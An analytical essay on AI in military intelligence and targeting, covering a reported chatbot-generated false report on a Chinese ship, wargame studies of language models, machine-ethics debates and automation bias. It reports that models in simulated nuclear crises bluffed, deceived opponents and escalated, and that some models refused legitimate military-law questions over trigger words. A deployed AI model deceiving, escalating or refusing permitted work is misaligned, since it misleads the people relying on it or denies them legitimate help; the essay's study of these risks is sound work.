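Twenty-seven years later, a false report about Chinese property, written with help from a chatbot, nearly led to another confrontation. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on anonymous sources.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.

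The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it within the military. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers would probably have reacted differently to a rough note that attributed the finding to a chatbot.

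The military made plans to intercept the ship, according to four sources in CNN's account, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the analyst's report and discovered that he or she had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

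CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, because *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Keating notes that CNN's report also doesn't explain exactly how the analyst reached the conclusion or how the error came to light. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but this looks like a misreading. In CNN's text, that analyst wrote the erroneous report and unnamed officials found the problem.

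It is also unclear how close the two countries came to fighting, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. The crew might have let the boarding party search the ship, and Beijing might have only protested furiously. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and a defence official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

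### Whether human judgement failed or worked

The analyst trusted the chatbot's identification enough to send it out as intelligence, and the people who received the report trusted it enough to launch aircraft. The operation stopped after somebody asked where the claim came from. Keating calls the analyst's error a textbook example of automation bias, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what the analyst checked.

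Faulty intelligence was a problem long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. One of CNN's sources said AI also lets people reach bad ideas faster.

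The rescue is limited evidence for human oversight, because it came very late and no rule seems to have guaranteed it. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Nobody outside the government knows how many other false reports went unchecked because the consequences were smaller. Still, an automated system that acted on the report as soon as it arrived would have left no time for anyone to catch the error.

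Political judgement may have helped in a way that is easy to overlook, by setting how sure the military needed to be. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *B* the net benefit of stopping a real shipment, and *C* the cost of boarding an innocent Chinese ship. Boarding is worthwhile only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the harm of boarding an innocent ship (*C*) equals the benefit of stopping a guilty one (*B*), the military needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the ship is guilty. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. An official who knows nothing about chatbots or nuclear components can therefore improve the decision by recognising that *C* is enormous and asking for better evidence. Unless the ship was about to reach port, the navy probably had time to check, because a cargo ship travelling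 at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in an hour.

It is unknown whether the officials reasoned like this. If they did, that would be a good argument for referring politically sensitive operations to people whose job is to think about *C*, and for requiring them to ask how the intelligence was produced. A diplomat is also more likely than a boarding team to suggest the intermediate option of 1993, an inspection that the other side accepts.

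International promises about human control don't cover errors like the one in the case of the ship, where people made every decision to act but the information was wrong. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the wider consensus on this but warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that leaders rely on.

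### The argument from legitimacy

Summers warns of a slower kind of political damage. Summers argues that Western countries have drawn much of their strength since 1945 from moral legitimacy. Dozens of countries aligned with them partly because law, democratic accountability and independent scrutiny limited how the West used force. Letting software speed up targeting until those limits exist only on paper would be what Summers calls a "strategic own goal". It would look like a gain in capability, and Western countries might win more engagements, but they could lose the support that made them powerful.

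The argument depends on AI targeting systems being different from earlier military technology. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a person has already made, and radar improves the information behind a decision. Automated air defences complete engagements on their own, but only in a narrow range of situations that people have specified beforehand. Summers argues that AI targeting systems produce a verdict faster than anyone can question it, and that governments will find it harder to restrict a judgement made within a process than a physical weapon.

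To show what the policy adviser adds, Summers imagines a compound in a densely populated area where intelligence has found a senior enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. A strike would be legal, and a system that scores targets by military value would put this one near the top. A policy adviser might ask whether the commander is the only person who could make the other side honour a ceasefire, whether the district's elders are about to change sides, or whether an ally's parliament votes next week on keeping its troops in the country. This information is unlikely to be in the targeting database, and some may be known to only a few people.

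Summers accepts that Western forces can't target at machine speed and keep their present form of oversight, and concludes that they should keep the software and redesign the oversight. He proposes that allied governments agree now, before the systems are fully integrated, on which judgements must stay human, and that they use the same technology to improve scrutiny.

The damage a given strike does to a country's legitimacy is hard to measure. Allies have stayed with the United States through wars that most of their voters opposed, so the damage may be smaller or slower than Summers fears. The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of the war. People abroad who were horrified by Minab were presumably reacting to the deaths of the children, whatever software the planners used. But an army that can't explain how it chose a target will struggle to persuade anyone that the strike was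 an honest mistake. Washington struggled to persuade Beijing of this in 1999 even though it had an explanation.

The more modest claim that hitting targets quickly isn't the same as winning has better support. According to UK Defence Journal, researchers warn that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time can increase lethality while displacing the human judgement and ingenuity that wars require. They describe the pace and size of the bombing in Iran and Gaza as historic, but don't yet regard either campaign as a strategic victory. This suggests that a count of destroyed targets can mislead an army much as the village scores did in Vietnam, though it doesn't prove that slower targeting would have done better.

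### Language models in simulated crises

If people forecast politics badly, a language model might do better, because it has been trained on far more diplomatic history than any adviser has read. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play national leaders in invented crises.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and colleagues. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. All five models the team tested, which are now obsolete, escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The worst behaviour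 came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, so some of the danger depended on how developers had trained the model.

Another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine* by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to stand in for a foreign government, because the model would have to predict particular actions, such as the response to a boarding or a strike.

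In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran a more demanding version with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose both a public signal and an actual move, which allowed it to bluff. The models reasoned at length about what the other side believed and sometimes deceived it. In about 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

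These results are alarming if a government plans to take a model's advice on escalation. They are weaker evidence about whether models can forecast political reactions. In Payne's games the opponent was another language model, so even predicting it perfectly wouldn't show that a model could predict the Chinese government. A game also removes much of what restrains real leaders, including their families, generals who may refuse an order, and the memory of Hiroshima. For the same reason, people may be bolder in an afternoon's wargame than they would be in office.

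A direct test would record probabilities from models and experienced diplomats before real events, for instance a 20 per cent chance that a neutral state will recall its ambassador within a week, and then compare both with what happened. The shortage of cases described above would limit this test. Governments also learn the reaction only to strikes they carry out, so if a model predicts that a strike will split an alliance and the president cancels it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

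Until such evidence exists, a safer use of a language model is to widen the adviser's list of possibilities. It could list the countries with citizens, investments or ships near a target, or describe how each government reacted to earlier incidents, and the adviser could check both against other sources. It could also help challenge a report before anyone acts on it, by listing innocent goods that might match the entries on a ship's manifest. This would help only if someone compared the list with the original manifest, which is the step the analyst's polished report made easy to skip.

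## Whether a machine could do the weighing, and who would answer for it

Given the same facts, one experienced officer may accept 30 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters and another may accept 200. Software might at least be more consistent, which is a reason to ask whether it could do the weighing instead. People who think it couldn't or shouldn't raise three objections. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules for a machine to follow, and the second is that machines would judge worse than people do. The third is that a person has to decide because someone must answer for the deaths, and it is the only objection that would still apply if software judged well.

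Most philosophers who debate this question have autonomous weapons in mind. Their arguments also apply to advisory software that rates a strike as worth the deaths it will cause, because the software has done the weighing even if an officer gives the order.

### Rules and practical wisdom

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a well-known version of the claim about rules in 2015. John Danaher's blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reduces it to three steps.

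1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. People can't codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that better engineering could never answer. An objection about poor sensors no longer applies once someone builds better ones, but these premises, if true, apply to every future machine.

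The case for the second premise goes back to Aristotle, who held that general statements about how to behave are true only for the most part. He thought a good person also needs practical wisdom, an ability gained from experience to see what a particular situation calls for. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. A rule against firing on ambulances, for example, needs an exception for an ambulance that the enemy is using to move rockets. That exception needs its own exception if there are also patients inside, unless perhaps the crew is about to fire the rockets at a town.

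Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a current targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets and still miss a reason to leave them alone, because nobody can train it on every factor that might matter. An officer might spare conscripts who are bathing in a river, for example, although the law permits the attack. Wood and Rebera add that if people could codify sensitivity to such reasons, somebody would probably have programmed it into the machines already.

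That inference is weak. Go masters could never write down their sense of a good position either, but in 2016 a program that had learned from millions of positions beat one of the best players in the world. Danaher makes the same objection to the first premise. With machine learning, the programmer supplies sample cases and the machine works out its own way of sorting them, so nobody has to state the principles. The idea predates 2015. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) distinguished "top-down" ways of programming morality from "bottom-up" ones. Aristotle's account also gives the objection a little support, since he thought people acquired practical wisdom through practice and not from a rulebook.

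Learning from examples is difficult because someone has to label them. A game of Go ends with a winner, but nothing that happens after a strike shows whether 50 deaths were excessive. A program trained on the decisions of officers who stop at 30 deaths would learn a different standard from one trained on officers who stop at 200. Either program would also be hard to inspect, because the rate at which it traded lives for military gain would be spread across millions of numbers rather than written in a formula, as *w* was for the convoy.

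Purves and colleagues also argue that even a machine that did the right thing would not be doing it for the right reasons. Danaher tests this with invented numbers. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A machine that understands nothing about morality does so 5 per cent of the time. The 15 people in every hundred whom only the soldier would wrongly attack would surely prefer the machine. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection can be outweighed if machines make far fewer mistakes, so in practice a lot depends on how machines' error rates compare with soldiers'.

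### Arkin's case for machines without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He measures them against human conduct rather than perfection, a comparison that *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* also supports.

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might behave more ethically in war than a human soldier. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed. It can carry better sensors and combine more information before shooting. It feels no fear or anger. People under stress tend to interpret new facts to fit what they already expect, and engineers can design a robot not to do this. A robot that accompanies soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some crimes.

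Arkin compares this with the human record, which is poor. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat civilians.

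These figures are a good reason to doubt that human presence alone protects anyone. They are weaker evidence about people who review software recommendations, because the troops surveyed were patrolling hostile streets, and some had lost friends there. An officer in a targeting cell is usually in no danger, so a robot's indifference to its own survival is no advantage there. Arkin also describes the opposite problem, "numbed killing", in which people who kill from a distance feel too little. If that is usual in targeting cells, removing emotion won't help. Arkin's points about combining information and resisting expectations apply much better to advisory software.

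Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the law, and he summarises it in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a collection from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The governor is a layer of software between the robot's plan and its weapon. It compares each proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and checks for a positive instruction from a human commander. If the attack breaks a prohibition, or the instruction is missing, the robot can't fire.

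Such a governor could enforce a ban on hitting anything on the no-strike list. Judging whether harm to civilians would be "excessive" is harder. Arkin concedes that ethical rules are usually abstract, change their meaning with the context and often conflict. In 2017 he thought this kind of technology was probably a decade or two from the battlefield. Language models have since made it much easier for a program to interpret a vague rule, but not much easier to check whether the interpretation is correct. The governor's best feature may be that it can only veto strikes, so a fault could make an army lose a target or let a bad strike go ahead, but it couldn't start one.

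*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes a similarly limited position. It argues against banning these weapons but doesn't claim that armies should use them, all things considered.

### What emotion adds

Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings and cruelty, but argues that soldiers can't judge well without them. On this view, emotions can disturb reasoning, but they are also part of how a person perceives a situation. Empathy and caution help people notice what matters in a confusing scene, and an awareness of how fragile life is makes them treat killing as serious.

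In *War and Technology*, French retells a case from Somalia in 1992. Michael Campbell, a colonel in the US Marines, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian settlement. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned towards the Americans. His crews begged for permission to fire first, and his superiors were shouting over the radio. Campbell refused, perhaps because something about how the turrets moved seemed wrong. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which the enemy had abandoned overnight. French asks how much harder it would have been to wait if a targeting system had also been flagging the tanks as urgent.

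People retell this powerful story because the hunch was right. Colonels who hesitated and lost their crews, or whose hunches told them to shoot, don't appear in ethics textbooks. Arkin could also cite the case, since an uncrewed vehicle could have waited without risking a crew, though the infantry around it would still have been in danger. The story does support the value of a general capacity for doubt. Nobody had trained Campbell to look for children in tanks, and a program trained only to recognize hostile tanks would have had no basis for holding fire.

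French also objects to comparing people and machines by counting mistakes, because the kind of mistake matters. A medical system that made fewer errors than human medics, but consistently underestimated the chances of one race or sex, would be wrong to use. The same goes for Danaher's 5 per cent. If all the machine's victims were farmers from one ethnic group whose clothes resembled a militia's, that group would have good reason to object, however many lives the machine saved elsewhere.

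### Tests of language models

Arkin wrote before today's language models existed, and researchers can now test what these models choose. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute ran 90 simulated crises with three models. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every country could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from messages to air strikes. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran it ten times per region with each model.

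The menu included strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on dual-use targets, such as power stations and railways, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each target type had a fixed casualty figure averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 86 for a refugee camp. Drinkall counted both kinds of strike and recorded their average and highest casualty figures.

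| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about a sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The casualty figure for strikes on civilian or dual-use targets averaged 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models' tolerance for civilian harm increased as the crisis went on. Region made little difference to how often the models struck civilian targets.

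Bombing a refugee camp is clearly wrong, so these strikes were crude failures rather than errors in weighing a close case. They were also a small share of what the models did. Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions that six countries can take in a simulation. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The differences between the models were not statistically significant for dual-use targets, which are the ones that require careful weighing. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show that officers would have done better.

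All three models are now outdated, and the best models did better in two newer tests. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions on American military law and ethics to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, with 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. Even strong models did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. A few refused some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their safety filters.

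One sample question describes a target of significant military value whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The two wrong answers are that any civilian death rules the attack out and that civilian deaths don't matter. Most of the experts in the proportionality experiment also rejected those extremes. The experts disagreed about whether a number like 15 is too many, which the question doesn't test.

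*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the real task. It turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios with legal traps, such as human shields or a military post next to a protected building. Military lawyers annotated the scenarios, and nine models then recommended what to do. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, complied with the law in 92 per cent of cases. Among small models that can run on equipment in the field, violation rates reached nearly 70 per cent. Having a model reason step by step before it answered reduced violations. Compressing models to fit smaller computers, or withholding information from them, made their decisions much worse.

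At the Iran campaign's pace of about 340 targets a day, an 8 per cent failure rate would mean some 27 unlawful recommendations daily. The real rate should be lower, because Li and colleagues built their scenarios around legal problems and most targets are simpler. The gap between large and small models may matter more. If the enemy is jamming a unit's communications, the unit can't reach a large model in a distant data centre. It would have to rely on a small one when it was hardest for anyone else to check the result.

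None of this shows that machines weigh lives worse than people. A fairer comparison would give the headquarters and air base scenarios repeatedly to both officers and current models, and apply the same three signs of reliability to both. A model might well be more consistent. But an army that used one model everywhere would apply the same standard everywhere, and if that standard were too permissive, there would be no stricter officers to offset it.

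### Copying a trusted person

In 2022 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which skilled people disagree, starting with battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. Because these decisions lack right answers, researchers look for the attributes that shape how trusted medics decide, measure them in a particular person, and adjust an algorithm to match. To test the result, they show medical professionals a set of decisions without revealing whether a person or an algorithm made them, and ask which decision-maker the professionals would be willing to delegate to.

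This replaces the question "is the decision right?" with "is it what someone we trust would do?", which researchers can at least measure. But someone still has to choose whom to trust. If engineers can match a system to a strict or a permissive officer, that choice determines how many civilians an army will kill, and engineers should not be the ones to make it. Trust can also be misplaced, since professionals may prefer a decision-maker who shares their blind spots.

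Triage is an easier case than targeting in one respect, because the medic wants every patient to live, whereas a targeting officer intends to kill some people and must decide how much the others count. Even so, French doubts that software would spare medics moral injury, a lasting loss of confidence in one's own or others' ability to act justly. A medic who follows the system and loses a patient may still feel guilty for not overriding it.

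### Why someone must answer

Even if the software became better than any officer, there would still be the question of who is responsible for the deaths it causes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. The designers may not have been able to foresee what the machine would learn, the commander may not have been able to control its actions, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap.

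The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the last step. It argues that a useful military robot would need to respond appropriately when people blamed it, so engineers should build robots that can. Blaming a robot might be a good way to correct it, but would do little for a bereaved family, because the robot loses nothing by being blamed and the blame would not be directed at the people who decided to send it.

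Wilson argues that the family is owed a minimal sign of respect for humanity, which is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to take a life and can give the reasons for it. The American military accepted responsibility for killing the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, but it couldn't say whether AI had helped to select the target, so it couldn't fully explain its reasons.

Even a program that predicted casualties perfectly would be applying somebody's view of how many deaths a target was worth, so better software doesn't remove the duty to answer for the decision. Relatives of the dead and people who live near the target can ask who set the acceptable number of deaths and why. So can the voters in whose name the army fights, and they can remove a minister who gives a bad answer, which they can't do with a program.

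Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, make a related argument on behalf of soldiers. They argue that combatants agree to give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A machine can't, so an army that sends one to kill them breaks the agreement. The argument doesn't help civilians, who never gave up the right. Nor has any soldier actually signed such an agreement, and one who had to choose might prefer a machine that reliably accepts surrender to a frightened man who doesn't.

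The argument from answerability is stronger, but it holds only if the person actually made the decision, a condition its supporters often overlook. If an officer approves 80 recommendations in a shift without examining any of them, and a family later asks why their house was on the list, the officer can only reply that the system put it there. A court could identify who approved the target, but the family still wouldn't know the reason for it. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a finite resource, and an officer who has used it on the first 30 targets may have little left for the other 50.

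For the approval to count, the officer must be able to find out what a recommendation is based on and have a real chance to refuse it. Otherwise, the people responsible are those who bought the system, set its limits and decided how fast the cell should work. The argument therefore shows that some person must be responsible for each decision to kill, but not that this person must be the operator at the screen.

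### Blame without control

Armies may nonetheless find it convenient to blame the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to a badly designed automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the manufacturer and the managers.

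A civilian case shows how this can happen. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly, which was to watch a machine that hardly ever needed help.

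Something similar could happen after Minab. The officers who produced the coordinates would be easy to punish, because their names are presumably on the file. But they didn't create the outdated record, and the senior commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about it had a choice the junior officers lacked.

A commander who set an impossible pace can just as easily blame the computer, and the company can reply, as Palantir has, that there is no evidence against its software. Both ways of avoiding blame could succeed in the same case, with a captain disciplined and a general excused. Armies could make this harder by recording what each person saw, how long they had, which warnings they overrode and who set the pace. Such a record would also protect an operator who had done everything possible with bad information.

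### Losing the skill of judging

If practical wisdom comes from practice, people who mostly approve recommendations may lose it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. A young officer who has always started from a ranked list of targets may never learn to build the case for or against one. That officer would then struggle to recognise a bad recommendation, and human review would weaken over the years without anyone deciding to remove it.

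The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. French quotes the engineer Mary Cummings, who lists skill degradation, complacency and loss of situational awareness among the measurable drawbacks of automation. That research mostly concerns pilots and other operators, whose skills are easier to test than moral skills. Wood and Rebera mention deskilling as a concern, but their argument for training character and judgement is philosophical and doesn't depend on measurements of either.

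Medicine offers a closer parallel. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. Finding a growth is also a visual skill, like recognising a school in a photograph. Deciding how many deaths a target is worth is a different skill, and it may fade more slowly or not at all, since officers also make moral decisions away from the screen.

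French cites another medical study, in which senior doctors tended to trust their own judgement over an AI system's advice, while less experienced ones second-guessed themselves and deferred to it. If officers in targeting cells behave the same way, the least experienced will get the least practice in judging for themselves, although they need it most. An army could test for this by giving the proportionality scenarios to officers who had used Maven for a year and to similar officers who had not. If the Maven users no longer accepted more deaths for a headquarters than for a small air base, they would have lost a distinction that most experts still make.

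The same software could also be used to teach officers. A commander might face only a few difficult decisions about strikes in a career, but a simulator could present that many in an afternoon. It could hide its recommendation until the officer had written down a decision and the reasons for it.

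## What time limits do to people who review recommendations

An instructor decides how long an officer gets in a simulator, but in a war the time for each target depends on how many targets there are and how many people share the work. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Working around the clock, a single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and twenty teams sharing the targets would have had about 29 minutes. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the single reviewer would have had just over four minutes for each target and the twenty teams about 85.

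### Why the minutes vary

The Pentagon hasn't published how many teams reviewed targets that day, so these figures only give a range. Having twenty teams also allows more time only for the steps they can divide among themselves. If one general or lawyer has to approve every strike, that person still has only 86 seconds for each, however many analysts there are.

Preparation matters as much as staffing. An army that plans its opening strikes can start reviewing them weeks ahead. With 30 days instead of one, the twenty teams would have had more than 14 hours per target. A vehicle that has just appeared on a drone feed can't be reviewed in advance. Early reviews are also useful only if somebody checks that they are still correct.

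Some targets also take much longer to review than others, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 900 of the thousand targets need five minutes each and the other 100 need three hours each. Reviewing them all takes 375 team-hours, and twenty teams have 480 in a day, so there is enough time. But the teams have to know which 100 targets are difficult. The school at Minab would have looked easy to review, because the record described it as part of a military base.

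### Trusting too much and too little

A good reviewer accepts correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance on a machine is usually called automation bias, and algorithm aversion means rejecting a trustworthy system.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled an armoured vehicle. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, an officer might not look at the photograph because a search of the no-strike list found nothing. Errors of omission are probably harder to notice, since nothing on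 the screen is wrong.

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. An analyst who has seen three false warnings about clinics may ignore a fourth that is correct. Kahn and colleagues count the shooting-down of Iran Air flight 655 as a case of aversion. Telling officers to be more sceptical may therefore replace one kind of error with the other. Reducing both requires officers to get better at telling good advice from bad, which usually takes time.

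Researchers worried about this long before Maven. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, wrote *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, about fields such as air traffic control and military command. She accepted high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails, but advised against them where time is short and conditions keep changing, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable there. She preferred to give the machine the monotonous work and keep the person actively involved, though she warned that automation bias could still affect people who made the final decision.

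### Why better software can be harder to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. People have less reason to check a system that they have seen get things right hundreds of times.

As software improves and reviewers come to trust it, their reviews can catch far fewer errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 200 are wrong. A wary reviewer catches 180 of the errors, or 90 per cent, and misses 20. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer now trusts it and catches just 2 of them, or 20 per cent, and misses 8. The better software is still safer overall because fewer errors get through.

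If twenty teams shared those 10 errors, each team would have one error to find every two days, among about 100 recommendations. The teams would put in 48 hours of work for each error, whether or not they found it. A commander short of staff might reasonably ask whether the review was worth it, and the low number of rejections would seem to support cutting it. Airports have a similar problem with luggage, and some add images of fake weapons to the X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. An army could plant false recommendations in the same way, provided something reliably stopped them before anyone fired.

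### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

The best evidence on how future officers handle such advice comes from an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

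Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. Ten timed rounds followed, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five easier timed rounds, participants could still see enough to work out the answer.

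After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds, participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for these conditions, and in others that the testing and training were still going on. In a few rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

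| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The switching rates in the second row come from the paper's tables. The paper's text gives rates about half as large, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, probably because it uses a different denominator. According to the text, the public switched in 12.1 per cent of rounds after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice. These add up to the table's overall rate of 23.2 per cent, whereas ordinary rates for two equal sets of rounds would average to it. The text therefore probably divides the switches after each kind of advice by all the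 rounds with advice of either kind. The cadets' figures fit this explanation less well, since 6.5 and 6.1 add up to 12.6 rather than 14, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent rates for following wrong advice include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The last row is more useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 rounds, so their rate is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent), but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

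The cause of the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may have helped, but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

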